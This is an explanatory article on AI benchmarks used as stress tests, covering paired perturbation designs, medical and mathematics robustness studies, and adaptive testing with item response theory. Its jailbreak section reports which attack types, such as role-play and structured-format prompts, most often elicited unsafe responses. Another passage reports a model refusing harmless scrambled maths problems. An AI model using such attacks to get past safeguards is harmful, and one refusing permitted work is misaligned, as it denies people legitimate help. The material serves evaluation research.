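# AI benchmarks as stress tests: how they work and what they cost in comparability, money and clarity

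## What changes when a benchmark becomes a stress test

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. A stress test varies or worsens the conditions to find where a system fails and how badly. The two may share most of their questions, but they differ in what the tester changes between runs and in what the tester reports. The change is called the stressor, and it can be a rewording, a harder task, a hostile user or a failing tool.

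### How an ordinary benchmark works

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a groove in a surface gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. An AI benchmark is also a fixed point, because every model gets the same items. Each item pairs an input with a desired output, and a judge, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each response passes. The score is the share of items a model passes, so a model that passes 900 of 1,000 scores 90%. A leaderboard ranks the models by score.

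ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark central to the deep-learning boom of the 2010s, followed this plan. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes its contest version, which had 1,000 categories, a fixed split between training and test images, and a public leaderboard. Scoring only required checking whether the model's label matched the human one.

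The design is cheap to run and tests every model the same way, and its statistical error is easy to calculate. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A score of 90% on 1,000 items has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.9 percentage points, which accounts only for chance in which items were drawn.

The most visible problem with benchmarks is saturation, when most models score near the top and the scores no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks, though its measure treats a 10,000-item test as if it had 100 items, which widens the error margins. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took a long time to saturate but now clearly has, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's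 Next?* (2026).

Test items also leak into models' training text. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited growing contamination when it withdrew support for a set of programming tasks it had published 18 months earlier. OpenAI also audited problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had test cases that reject working code.

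Even when a test hasn't leaked, developers can train towards it, and some do so more than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems agreed much more closely once every model had received the same kind of practice on the task.

Finally, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) argues that accuracy on one fixed wording of each question can hide a model's failures on other wordings. It proposes reporting three figures instead: accuracy when the model must answer every rewording correctly, average accuracy across rewordings, and accuracy when one correct answer is enough.

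These complaints call for different remedies. Harder items relieve saturation, at least for a while, fresh items deal with leaks, and equal practice evens out preparation. None of these reveals a hidden failure, because the average itself hides it. To find it, a tester has to change the conditions and keep the results for each condition separate.

### Where the term comes from

Engineers had long run systems beyond their normal operating capacity to find weaknesses and confirm that the systems met their specifications. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) brought the practice and its name to language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

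They sorted by cause a sample of the mistakes that the best model of its kind made on MultiNLI, then a standard benchmark for the task. Heavy or slight word overlap between the two sentences accounted for 29% of the errors, and strong negation words for 13%. A program then generated large sets of new items, each targeting one weakness. Competence tests swapped a word for its opposite ("love" for "hate") or changed a number. Distraction tests added a phrase that doesn't affect the answer, such as "and true is true". Noise tests introduced spelling errors.

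The best model scored 74.2% on the benchmark but only 15.1% on the antonym test. The second score is far below chance because models tended to treat two sentences with nearly the same words as agreeing. Bad labels explain only a small part of the 59-point drop. Three people checked 100 of the antonym items, and at least two of them accepted the "contradiction" label in 86 cases.

The headline drop also hides a change in ranking. The model that led the benchmark came last of six on four of the six stress tests. This result should carry less weight because Naik and colleagues built the tests from that model's own errors, and a rival with different weaknesses was affected less. In general, a test aimed at one model's failures is good for examining that model but doubtful for ranking it against others.

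The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits Naik and colleagues with introducing the term "stress test" to the field and lists several later tests, on definitions, word meaning and how phrases combine. It puts adversarial evaluation, in which someone generates data to fool a target model, under a separate heading. In the broader sense of the term, adversarial evaluation is also a stress test, because an adversary is one more hostile condition.

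The other root of current usage is D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source and yet behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues wanted tests that could expose the difference. They start from a "contract", an explicit statement of how the model should behave, and a stress test is an attempt to prove the contract false. Their designs come in three types:

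- A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature, such as patients' skin type, and compares the scores.
- A shifted test draws its items from a changed source, such as pixelated photographs.
- A contrastive test alters a single input and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

The main demonstration used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained with the same data and code. The copies differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting point of training. On ordinary ImageNet images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not detectably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, although a sample of 50 cannot rule out a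 weak correlation.

This is a stronger finding than a fall in scores, because if all models fell equally, the old benchmark could still be used to choose the best one. The stress test separated models that had scored about the same on the benchmark. Adding more ordinary images would have done little to reveal those differences, because ordinary scores predicted so little about scores under stress.

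Neither group proposed abolishing benchmarks. Naik and colleagues intended their tests to supplement them, as do more recent users of the term. For example, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) recommends that medical evaluators report stress test results alongside accuracy and base release audits on those stress test results.

### Four numbers an evaluation can report

A tester who has run a model under several conditions can boil the results down in at least four ways.

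Average performance, the familiar measure, is the sum of each condition's score times its weight. Designers choose the weights, and in most benchmarks they count every item equally without saying that this is a choice.

Loss under a stated stressor is the score in ordinary conditions minus the score with the stressor present. It isolates the effect of one change, but it means little without the starting score. When Naik and colleagues padded the first sentence with empty phrases, the leading model fell 26 points to 48.2% and the simplest model fell 15.5 points to 48.0%. Judged by loss alone, the simplest model looks much sturdier, even though the two scored almost the same under the stressor.

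To find the difficulty at which the target fails half the time, the tester orders tasks by difficulty, for example by length or number of steps, and looks for the point where the success rate crosses 50%. Unlike percentage scores, which bunch up near 100%, this measure can keep rising, provided someone keeps supplying harder tasks. It needs a trustworthy scale of difficulty. A common starting point is the Rasch scale from educational testing, which places items and test-takers on the same line.

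A stress test can also report the worst result found within the test budget, which is the attempts, rounds, computing and human time allowed. The real worst case is at least as bad as this result, and further searching can lower the figure but never raise it. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers will usually lower it faster than a fixed list of trials.

Suppose a benchmark tests two models under ten equally weighted conditions. Model A scores 90 in each. Model B scores 98 in nine and 20 in the tenth.

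| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten conditions | 90 | 90.2 |
| Loss in the tenth condition, against the first | 0 | 78 |
| Point where success falls to half, if the conditions run from easy to hard | beyond the tenth | between the ninth and the tenth |
| Worst result after trying all ten | 90 | 20 |
| Worst result after trying five at random | 90 | 98 or 20, with equal chances |

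B wins on average, 90.2 to 90, and loses on the worst case, 20 to 90. Nobody has made a mistake in either calculation.

B's lead depends almost entirely on the weights. If the tenth condition makes up a share *w* of real use, B's average is 98 − 78*w*, which drops below A's 90 once *w* passes about 10.3%. Equal weighting sets *w* at 10%, just below that threshold. If the condition occurs once in a hundred uses, B averages 97.2 and is the better choice for anyone who can tolerate an occasional collapse. If it occurs once in five, B averages 82.4. Without knowing how often the condition occurs, an evaluator cannot tell which model has the higher average in practice.

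The last row of the table is the more worrying one. A tester who can run only five conditions has an even chance of missing the bad one, and would then report B as better on the worst case too. A worst result is therefore close to meaningless unless it is published with the number of conditions tested. It is safest to publish the failure profile, here the ten scores for each model, because a reader can calculate every other figure in the table from it.

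### The case for keeping scores

The field has made a lot of progress by chasing averages, even though they mislead so easily. The best explanation available, from Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University in *Compass and certificate*, is that people use the same score in two ways. As a compass, a score only has to point towards better models. As a certificate, it has to show that a system is good enough for some purpose, so the level itself must be right. Koyejo argues that defenders of benchmarks are usually defending their use as a compass while critics attack their use as a certificate, and that both are correct.

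Evidence from the ImageNet era suggests that a benchmark can rank models reliably even when their scores don't hold up on new data. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. On the 10,000 new images, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points across models from a decade of research, but the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, ranked 64th on both test sets. The top model fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but their original scores had differed by only 0.4 points.

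Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the fall in accuracy. Chance in which images were selected could explain about one point. Years of tuning against the same test images could in theory explain much more, but the newest models, which had been tuned the most, fell slightly less than older ones: each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. The third explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. When the team kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. The team had carefully tried to keep the test the same, yet accuracy fell by roughly five years' worth of progress, while the ranking of the models barely changed.

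Language models show a similar pattern when questions are reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six benchmarks, using five computer-generated paraphrases of each question. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. But Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order, stayed above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.9 means that about 95 in 100 pairs of models keep their order.

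However, those 34 models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and a ranking is easy to preserve when the gaps are wide. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rebuilt several benchmarks from part of their items. With 30% of the items in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the overall order held up well, at a tau of 0.885. But among pairs of models from different developers that had scored within one point of each other, 48.4% swapped places, about what chance would produce. People choosing between two leading models are usually comparing a pair like this.

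Rewording the instructions can also disrupt results more than rewording the questions. *State of What Art?* (2024) found pairs of equally valid instructions that produced very different rankings. Its most dramatic examples are the worst pairs it found, and it tried each instruction on only 100 samples, so some of the difference is noise. Still, a changed instruction affects every item, so its effects are less likely to cancel out than those of thousands of separate paraphrases.

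A deeper doubt is whether rankings stay stable when models learn from different data. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for tests designed specially for AI, accepts that many later studies replicated the stability of rankings, but adds the condition that the models must have learned from the same data. The ImageNet classifiers largely had, but today's language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed collections. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* compares the result to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed harder. The paraphrase study seems to contradict this, since its 34 models came from many developers and still kept their order. Probably, a model that has practised a type of question keeps its advantage when the question is reworded, so the ranking stays the same even if it is wrong.

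The argument therefore supports using benchmarks to track progress over the years, to choose between training ideas inside a laboratory, and to weed out models that are plainly behind. It doesn't support reading 90% as a real-world success rate or picking a winner from a near-tie. It also doesn't cover a change in the quantity reported. Recht and colleagues compared average scores on similar sets of images, whereas models A and B swap ranks on the same items when the worst result replaces the mean.

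It does not defend the certificate either, and Koyejo does not claim that it does. A laboratory that misreads its compass wastes a training run and bears the loss itself. When an unready system passes certification, the harm usually falls on people who had no say in the measurement. A company in doubt can run a pilot before it commits, but a regulator often cannot, and developers will optimise against whatever threshold the rule contains. Adequate certificates exist in narrow fields such as medical devices and aviation, but Koyejo concludes that people mostly do not yet know how to build one for open-ended AI systems.

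## Changing one condition at a time

The simplest stress test changes one thing about an existing benchmark. The tester runs the original items, applies a stated change to each one, runs the changed items on the same target with the same settings and judge, and reports the difference between the two scores. This is a paired design because each changed item has an unchanged version.

### Why pairing works

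Test questions vary a lot in difficulty, so if a tester compared plain questions with a separate set of altered ones, the altered set might happen to be based on harder questions. Comparing each question with its own altered version cancels out these differences in difficulty. That leaves the effect of the change plus some noise, since a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Running the unchanged questions twice shows how large the noise is.

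Pairing also makes the estimate more precise for the same number of items. Let *b* be the number of items that the target passes before the change and fails after it, and *c* the number that it fails before and passes after. Across *n* items, the loss is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. If the target goes from 900 passes in 1,000 to 850, with *b* = 70 and *c* = 20, the loss is 5 percentage points with a 95% margin of about ±1.8. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 items with the same scores would give a margin of ±2.9.

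The test is easy to repeat because the tester fixes the items, the change and the judge in advance. Another laboratory can run the same pairs on next year's model and directly compare how much each model's score drops.

The change must alter only what the tester means it to alter. Several well-known results look weaker when checked for this.

### The resilience gap

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI system answer a request that it would normally refuse. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures the effect of jailbreaks with a paired design and calls the result the resilience gap:

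resilience gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied it to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm.

The baseline rate describes the 264 requests selected for the test, not harmful requests in general. The team tried about 12,000 prompts on twelve systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. From these, it favoured prompts that most systems handled safely, so that the attacks could turn safe responses into unsafe ones. Two reviewers then picked requests that were short and easy to transform.

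Each system received the requests plainly and then in attack form, always as a single text message. The team took twelve attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but analysed only eleven because the judge, a group of language models, could not handle the twelfth. The judge marked a response unsafe if it endorsed the harmful behaviour, complied as though the request were routine, or gave help someone could act on.

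Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The hazards differed widely:

| Hazard | Unsafe at baseline | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
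| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The attacks nearly eliminated the differences between hazards. Maple and colleagues reason that when systems refuse a request more reliably in plain form, an attack has more refusal behaviour to bypass. That is plausible, but the baseline rates rest on small counts. Each hazard has 192 baseline responses (24 requests to each of eight systems), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three responses.

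The kind of attack also made a large difference. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoded text, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording each did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, barely above the overall baseline.

Hardly any of the systems had a gap close to the average of 7.57 points. The three small systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, which may be slightly too high because the team used one of them to build the attacks. Given the overall average, the five large systems must have averaged slightly below zero. Among them, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, and GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

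In an earlier version of the benchmark, the gap for text systems was 19.8 points. It has since fallen, but MLCommons also changed the systems, the requests, the attacks and the judge. Pairing controls only for differences within a run, so the fall is not evidence of progress.

### How an attack can make a system look safer

A system with a negative gap gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but say they cannot choose between them from their data. The system may be robust. It may fail to decode the disguised request and therefore give a harmless reply, although the large systems should be better at decoding than the small ones. The judge may miss the harm in a garbled response. Or the system may detect the format of a jailbreak and refuse regardless of the content.

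A test with no harmful content provides good evidence that the last of these happens. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 fixed text changes to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One change reversed the word order, and another wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. For nearly every change, the prompt explained how to undo it. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly by refusing. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

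On a jailbreak benchmark, this habit would count as resilience. A tester can tell the two apart by putting harmless requests into the same disguises and counting how many the system answers. MLCommons says it may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future. For now, it advises reading safety results alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing is safe by default.

Like any loss, the gap is also hard to interpret without the starting score. It is zero both for a system that refuses every request and for one that grants every harmful request. MLCommons grades systems on their rate of unsafe responses under attack, relative to a reference system, and uses the gap to show how much the attacks added to that rate.

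### Medical questions without the picture

A small gap is a good result in a jailbreak test, but in other paired tests a small loss can be a bad sign. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash.

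They began by removing the images. For a harder version of this test, they picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text. They then shuffled the answer options on those questions, and replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones. Finally, for 40 questions, they swapped the image for one that matched a wrong option, so that the correct answer changed. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

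| Model | NEJM, image removed | JAMA, image removed | 175 image-dependent questions, image removed | Same 175, no image, options shuffled | 40 questions, image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −13.3 | −3.7 | −28.6 | −5.7 | −31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −14.9 | −9.9 | −30.3 | −4.0 | −33.3 |
| o3 | −13.9 | −2.1 | −24.0 | −6.3 | −24.2 |
| o4-mini | −9.4 | −2.0 | −25.2 | 0.0 | −34.2 |
| GPT-4o | −29.6 | −1.1 | −42.9 | −2.9 | +5.0 |

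The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored below 40% on both journals even with the images.

The losses on JAMA were small mostly because of the questions themselves. GPT-5 scored 82.9% without seeing any images, and the clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged most JAMA questions solvable from the text. On the 175 image-dependent questions, models lost 24 to 43 points. Those losses should have been larger, because a model that cannot see the image should score about 20% with five options, and GPT-5 scored 37.7%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the right response when the image is missing.

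Gu and colleagues also combine five of their tests into one robustness score, which treats a loss of accuracy inconsistently. A model's score falls if it loses accuracy when the images are removed from the full sets, but also if it keeps its accuracy when they are removed from the 175. The first rule would penalize a model that used the images properly, so the separate results are more informative than the total.

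Replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones gave the clearest evidence of shortcuts. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is exactly chance. Its earlier above-chance accuracy must have depended on familiar combinations of question and options, perhaps memorised from the web. With images, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

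The other two tests are less convincing. When the options were shuffled, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without images but eight more with them. Gu and colleagues take the loss as a sign that models rely on the position of answers, and suggest that the gain is probably chance. Without a count of how many questions flipped each way, either change could be chance. In the image-swapping test, the team concedes that the new images may have been harder to read, so part of the 32-point fall may come from difficulty rather than from models failing to use the images.

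Gu and colleagues conclude that high leaderboard scores do not directly show readiness for medical use, and that developers treat benchmarks as interchangeable even though the benchmarks test quite different things. They want scores broken down by what each benchmark demands, such as visual detail or steps of reasoning. They also found that newer models did better even under the stricter conditions, so progress was real but modest. Their evidence best supports the narrower claim that a high JAMA score does little to show that a model can read medical images.

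### Rewritten mathematics questions

Mathematics has the longest record of paired tests on language models, and it is also where changes that alter more than one thing have caused the most trouble. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, which gave 5,000 variants. Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the variants than on the originals. New names had little effect on scores, and new numbers had a larger one.

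Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Two models subtracted those five from the total. One model's accuracy fell by more than 65% on such questions. They suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

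This conclusion went further than the evidence. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the names-and-numbers test on 20 of the original models, using a statistical method that allows each question its own difficulty. The change in accuracy was statistically significant in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. After adjustment for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

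One of the eight, phi-2, showed no significant loss when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so its weakness was probably in calculation. The other twelve models may also have had small losses, which are hard to detect with only 100 original questions. But "cannot reason" is a poor description of these models, because some failed for different reasons and others did not measurably fail.

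Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses. Other researchers checked whether extra length alone could explain failures on longer questions. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), neutral filler as long as an added condition changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. Newer models seem less affected by distraction. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and found that only GPT-4o mini, the oldest model it names, collapsed under distracting context.

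Newer models also lose little when the names and numbers change. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models and settings, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on GSM-Symbolic. The average loss was 2.36 points, and GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting lost 1.28.

Singh and colleagues then changed each question's story while keeping its numbers and answer, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. The average loss on GSM8K grew to 4.02 points. Some of the loss probably comes from how they built the set. To remove easy questions, they discarded many variants on which three older models all agreed, which tilts the remaining set towards harder ones. Some rewrites also added a step. In one version of a shopping problem, the shopper has $11 left in change, while in another she has 1% of her $1,100 left, so the model must first calculate that amount.

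Automatic rewriting can also leave questions with wrong reference answers. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked the output of three earlier rewriting methods and found wrong reference answers in about 5% to 13% of rewritten GSM8K questions and about 13% to 20% of rewritten questions from MATH, a harder set. If 20% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem appears to lose 20 percentage points.

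Their remedy is to keep a rewritten question only if a program can prove its answer in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Several of the models they tested still lost accuracy on the verified questions, so broken answer keys do not explain every loss. But the method produced a usable rewrite for 88% of GSM8K questions, only 59% of MATH questions, and very few competition problems. The remaining questions are the ones the proving software could handle, so they may be easier than average.

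Golikov and colleagues avoid the problem by scrambling only the text, so the answer cannot change. Open-weight models did much worse on their test than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with average losses of up to 54%. But the scrambling also left models less room to answer, because unscrambling used up part of their text limit, and an answer that ran past the limit counted as a failure.

These results suggest that the strongest models now handle new names, new numbers and most scrambled text well, while weaker models often do not. A drop of two or three points on a rewritten test set should not worry anyone until the tester has ruled out larger numbers, extra steps and errors in the answer key as causes.

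### What a fixed list of changes misses

Testers who work from a fixed list find only the failures they thought to look for. Mirzadeh and colleagues varied names, numbers and clauses, so they could not have discovered that a model would refuse to read scrambled text. MLCommons used only known attacks, so a gap near zero shows resistance to those attacks but not necessarily to new ones.

Changing one thing at a time also misses failures that need two changes at once. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, new names and numbers lowered scores by 2.36 points and a new story lowered them by 4.02. Making both changes lowered scores by 8.28 points, more than the 6.38 that the separate drops add up to. The comparison is rough, because the filter kept different questions in each set, but the same thing happened when they added new stories to the questions in GSM-Plus, a broader collection of altered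 questions. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 13 changes that can each be made or left out independently produce 8,192 conditions.

Finally, developers can train on the list. Once altered questions are public, they can also leak into training text, as the originals did. Singh and colleagues found flawed variants whose changed numbers no longer led to the answer in the key. Models sometimes gave that answer anyway, which suggests that they had memorised it.

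MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret partly for this reason, and Singh and colleagues generate new variants for each run. Both measures protect specific test items, but a developer can still train a model on the same type of change. A model trained on thousands of problems with irrelevant clauses will learn to count the small kiwis, but it may be no better at ignoring a misleading chart or a stray paragraph in a contract.

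## Matching difficulty to the model

Giving every model the same items wastes many of them. A strong model passes the easy items almost regardless of the stressor, and a weak model fails the hard ones, so neither result helps much in measuring the model's capability. Educational testers had the same problem with paper exams, which needed questions for every level of candidate. They solved it by placing questions and candidates on a single scale, then giving each candidate questions near their level.

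### One scale for models and items

Item response theory is the statistics behind such scales. It predicts the chance that a particular test-taker passes a particular item. In its simplest form, the Rasch model of 1960, each test-taker has one number, ability, and each item has one number, difficulty:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model's chance of passing an item depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model passes half the time. Both are measured in logits, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the odds unchanged, so testers have to choose a zero point, often the average ability of a reference group of models.

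Testers calibrate the items' difficulties by running the reference models on all of them. A program then finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Human intuition is a poor substitute because language models easily do some tasks that people find complex, and *Position* notes that they can fail to judge whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger.

Once the difficulties are known, each response adds *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about the model's ability, where *p* is the model's chance of passing that item. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.1 logits requires 100 units.

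| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Chance of passing | Information per response | Responses needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | about 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | about 950 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | about 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 15,000 |

Easy items give a less precise estimate of a model's ability, even though a tester can measure a pass rate near 95% more precisely than one near 50%. With 400 responses, the standard error of the pass rate is 2.5 percentage points on items at the model's own level and only about 1 point on items three logits easier. But at the model's own level, the pass rate rises by 25 points per logit of ability, so an error of 2.5 points shifts the ability estimate by 0.1 logits. On the easier items, it rises by only 4.5 points per logit, so an error of 1 point shifts the estimate by more than 0.2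 logits.

Richer versions of the theory give each item more parameters. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability, and a guessing parameter allows for weak models that pass by luck. Leaving guessing aside, an item with discrimination *a* carries *a*² times as much information as an item with discrimination 1 and the same chance of being passed. If an item's discrimination is negative, meaning better models are more likely to fail it, its answer key is probably wrong.

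### The adaptive loop

Computerised adaptive testing uses the scale to pick items during the test. The ATLAS system, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, works as follows:

1. Assume that the model's ability is zero, and give it the item whose difficulty is closest to zero.
2. Update the ability estimate from all the responses so far, starting from an assumption about how abilities are spread.
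3. Calculate how much information each unused item would add at the new estimate, and choose at random among the best five, so that the test does not lean on the same few items.
4. Repeat until the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

Test-takers who pass an item usually get a harder one next, and those who fail get an easier one. *Position* uses this to explain why strong candidates often feel that the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, gets harder as they go.

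Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on the public results of more than 3,000 models. With the threshold set at 0.1, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference. A Rasch test would need 400, according to the table above. ATLAS needs fewer because it picks highly discriminating items. For 41 items to reach the threshold, each must provide almost ten times the information of a Rasch item at the model's own level, which requires a discrimination of about 3 or more.

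The estimates were less precise than the stopping rule implied. A standard error of 0.1 should give an average error of about 0.08 logits, but the estimates differed from those based on the full set of items by an average of 0.157 logits. One likely cause is that the loop tends to select items whose discrimination was overestimated during calibration. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the average error was only 0.064 logits, so the problem does not affect every benchmark.

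The size of the reduction also depends on the comparison. ATLAS's 41 items are over 99% fewer than the full 5,600, but Li and colleagues also tried 100 items drawn at random. For predicting a model's accuracy on all of HellaSwag, the average error was 2.0 percentage points with ATLAS and 2.4 with the random items. On TruthfulQA, ATLAS used 48 items and did slightly worse than the random items, with an error of 2.3 points against 2.1. Adaptive selection therefore needed roughly half as many items as a random sample of similar accuracy.

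Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the scale from the effect of the item selection. Their method, from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination, based on the results of 102 models. They used it to follow six language models through training, on six benchmarks. One measure was how far a model's rank on one benchmark lay from its rank on another that tests the same skill. The other was how much the score jumped about between successive stages of training. The table shows both for tests of 100 items, and lower is better:

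| Method | Rank distance | Fluctuation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, scored by ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, scored by ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Scoring by ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, and adaptive selection for most of the improvement in stability. On MMLU, the method beat random sampling on both measures with a fiftieth of the items. It also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in an adaptive set compared with 0.75 in a random set of 100 MMLU questions. With 500 items per benchmark, the advantage in rank distance nearly vanished (8.3 against 9.1), but the scores were still about twice as stable.

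*Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, argues for adaptive testing in general. Its central argument is that AI systems are similar enough for the statistics to work, because they share an architecture, a training method and probably much of their training text. It acknowledges that researchers have not yet shown whether methods made for people fully apply to AI, or whether the field needs its own "machine psychometrics".

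One unsettled question is how to treat a model that passes hard items and fails easy ones. Li and colleagues describe two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. ATLAS scored one at 1.2 and the other at 0.6 because the first had passed more of the hard items. Since their totals were equal, the first must also have failed more of the easy ones. *Position* suggests flagging this pattern as a sign of guessing or leaked questions. Testers should probably look at the responses before ranking such a model higher.

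### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking both need a large bank of items that many models have already answered, and such a bank can run out of items suited to stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these items, and the scale does not distinguish them by difficulty.

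Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) try to get around both limits in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, calibrates its items on only nine models and generates new items when a model falls outside the scale. It has a separate scale for each of four behaviours:

- refusing harmful requests;
- answering harmless requests that look suspicious, where the failure is over-refusal;
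- following instructions that come with strict constraints;
- standing by a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one, which researchers call resistance to sycophancy.

Each item combines a plain request with up to three modifications meant to make it harder, such as a role-play frame, a word limit or an appeal to authority. A model passes a harmful request by responding safely, so the "hard" items are those most likely to produce a harmful answer. The modifications for these requests come from a published list of 397 jailbreak techniques.

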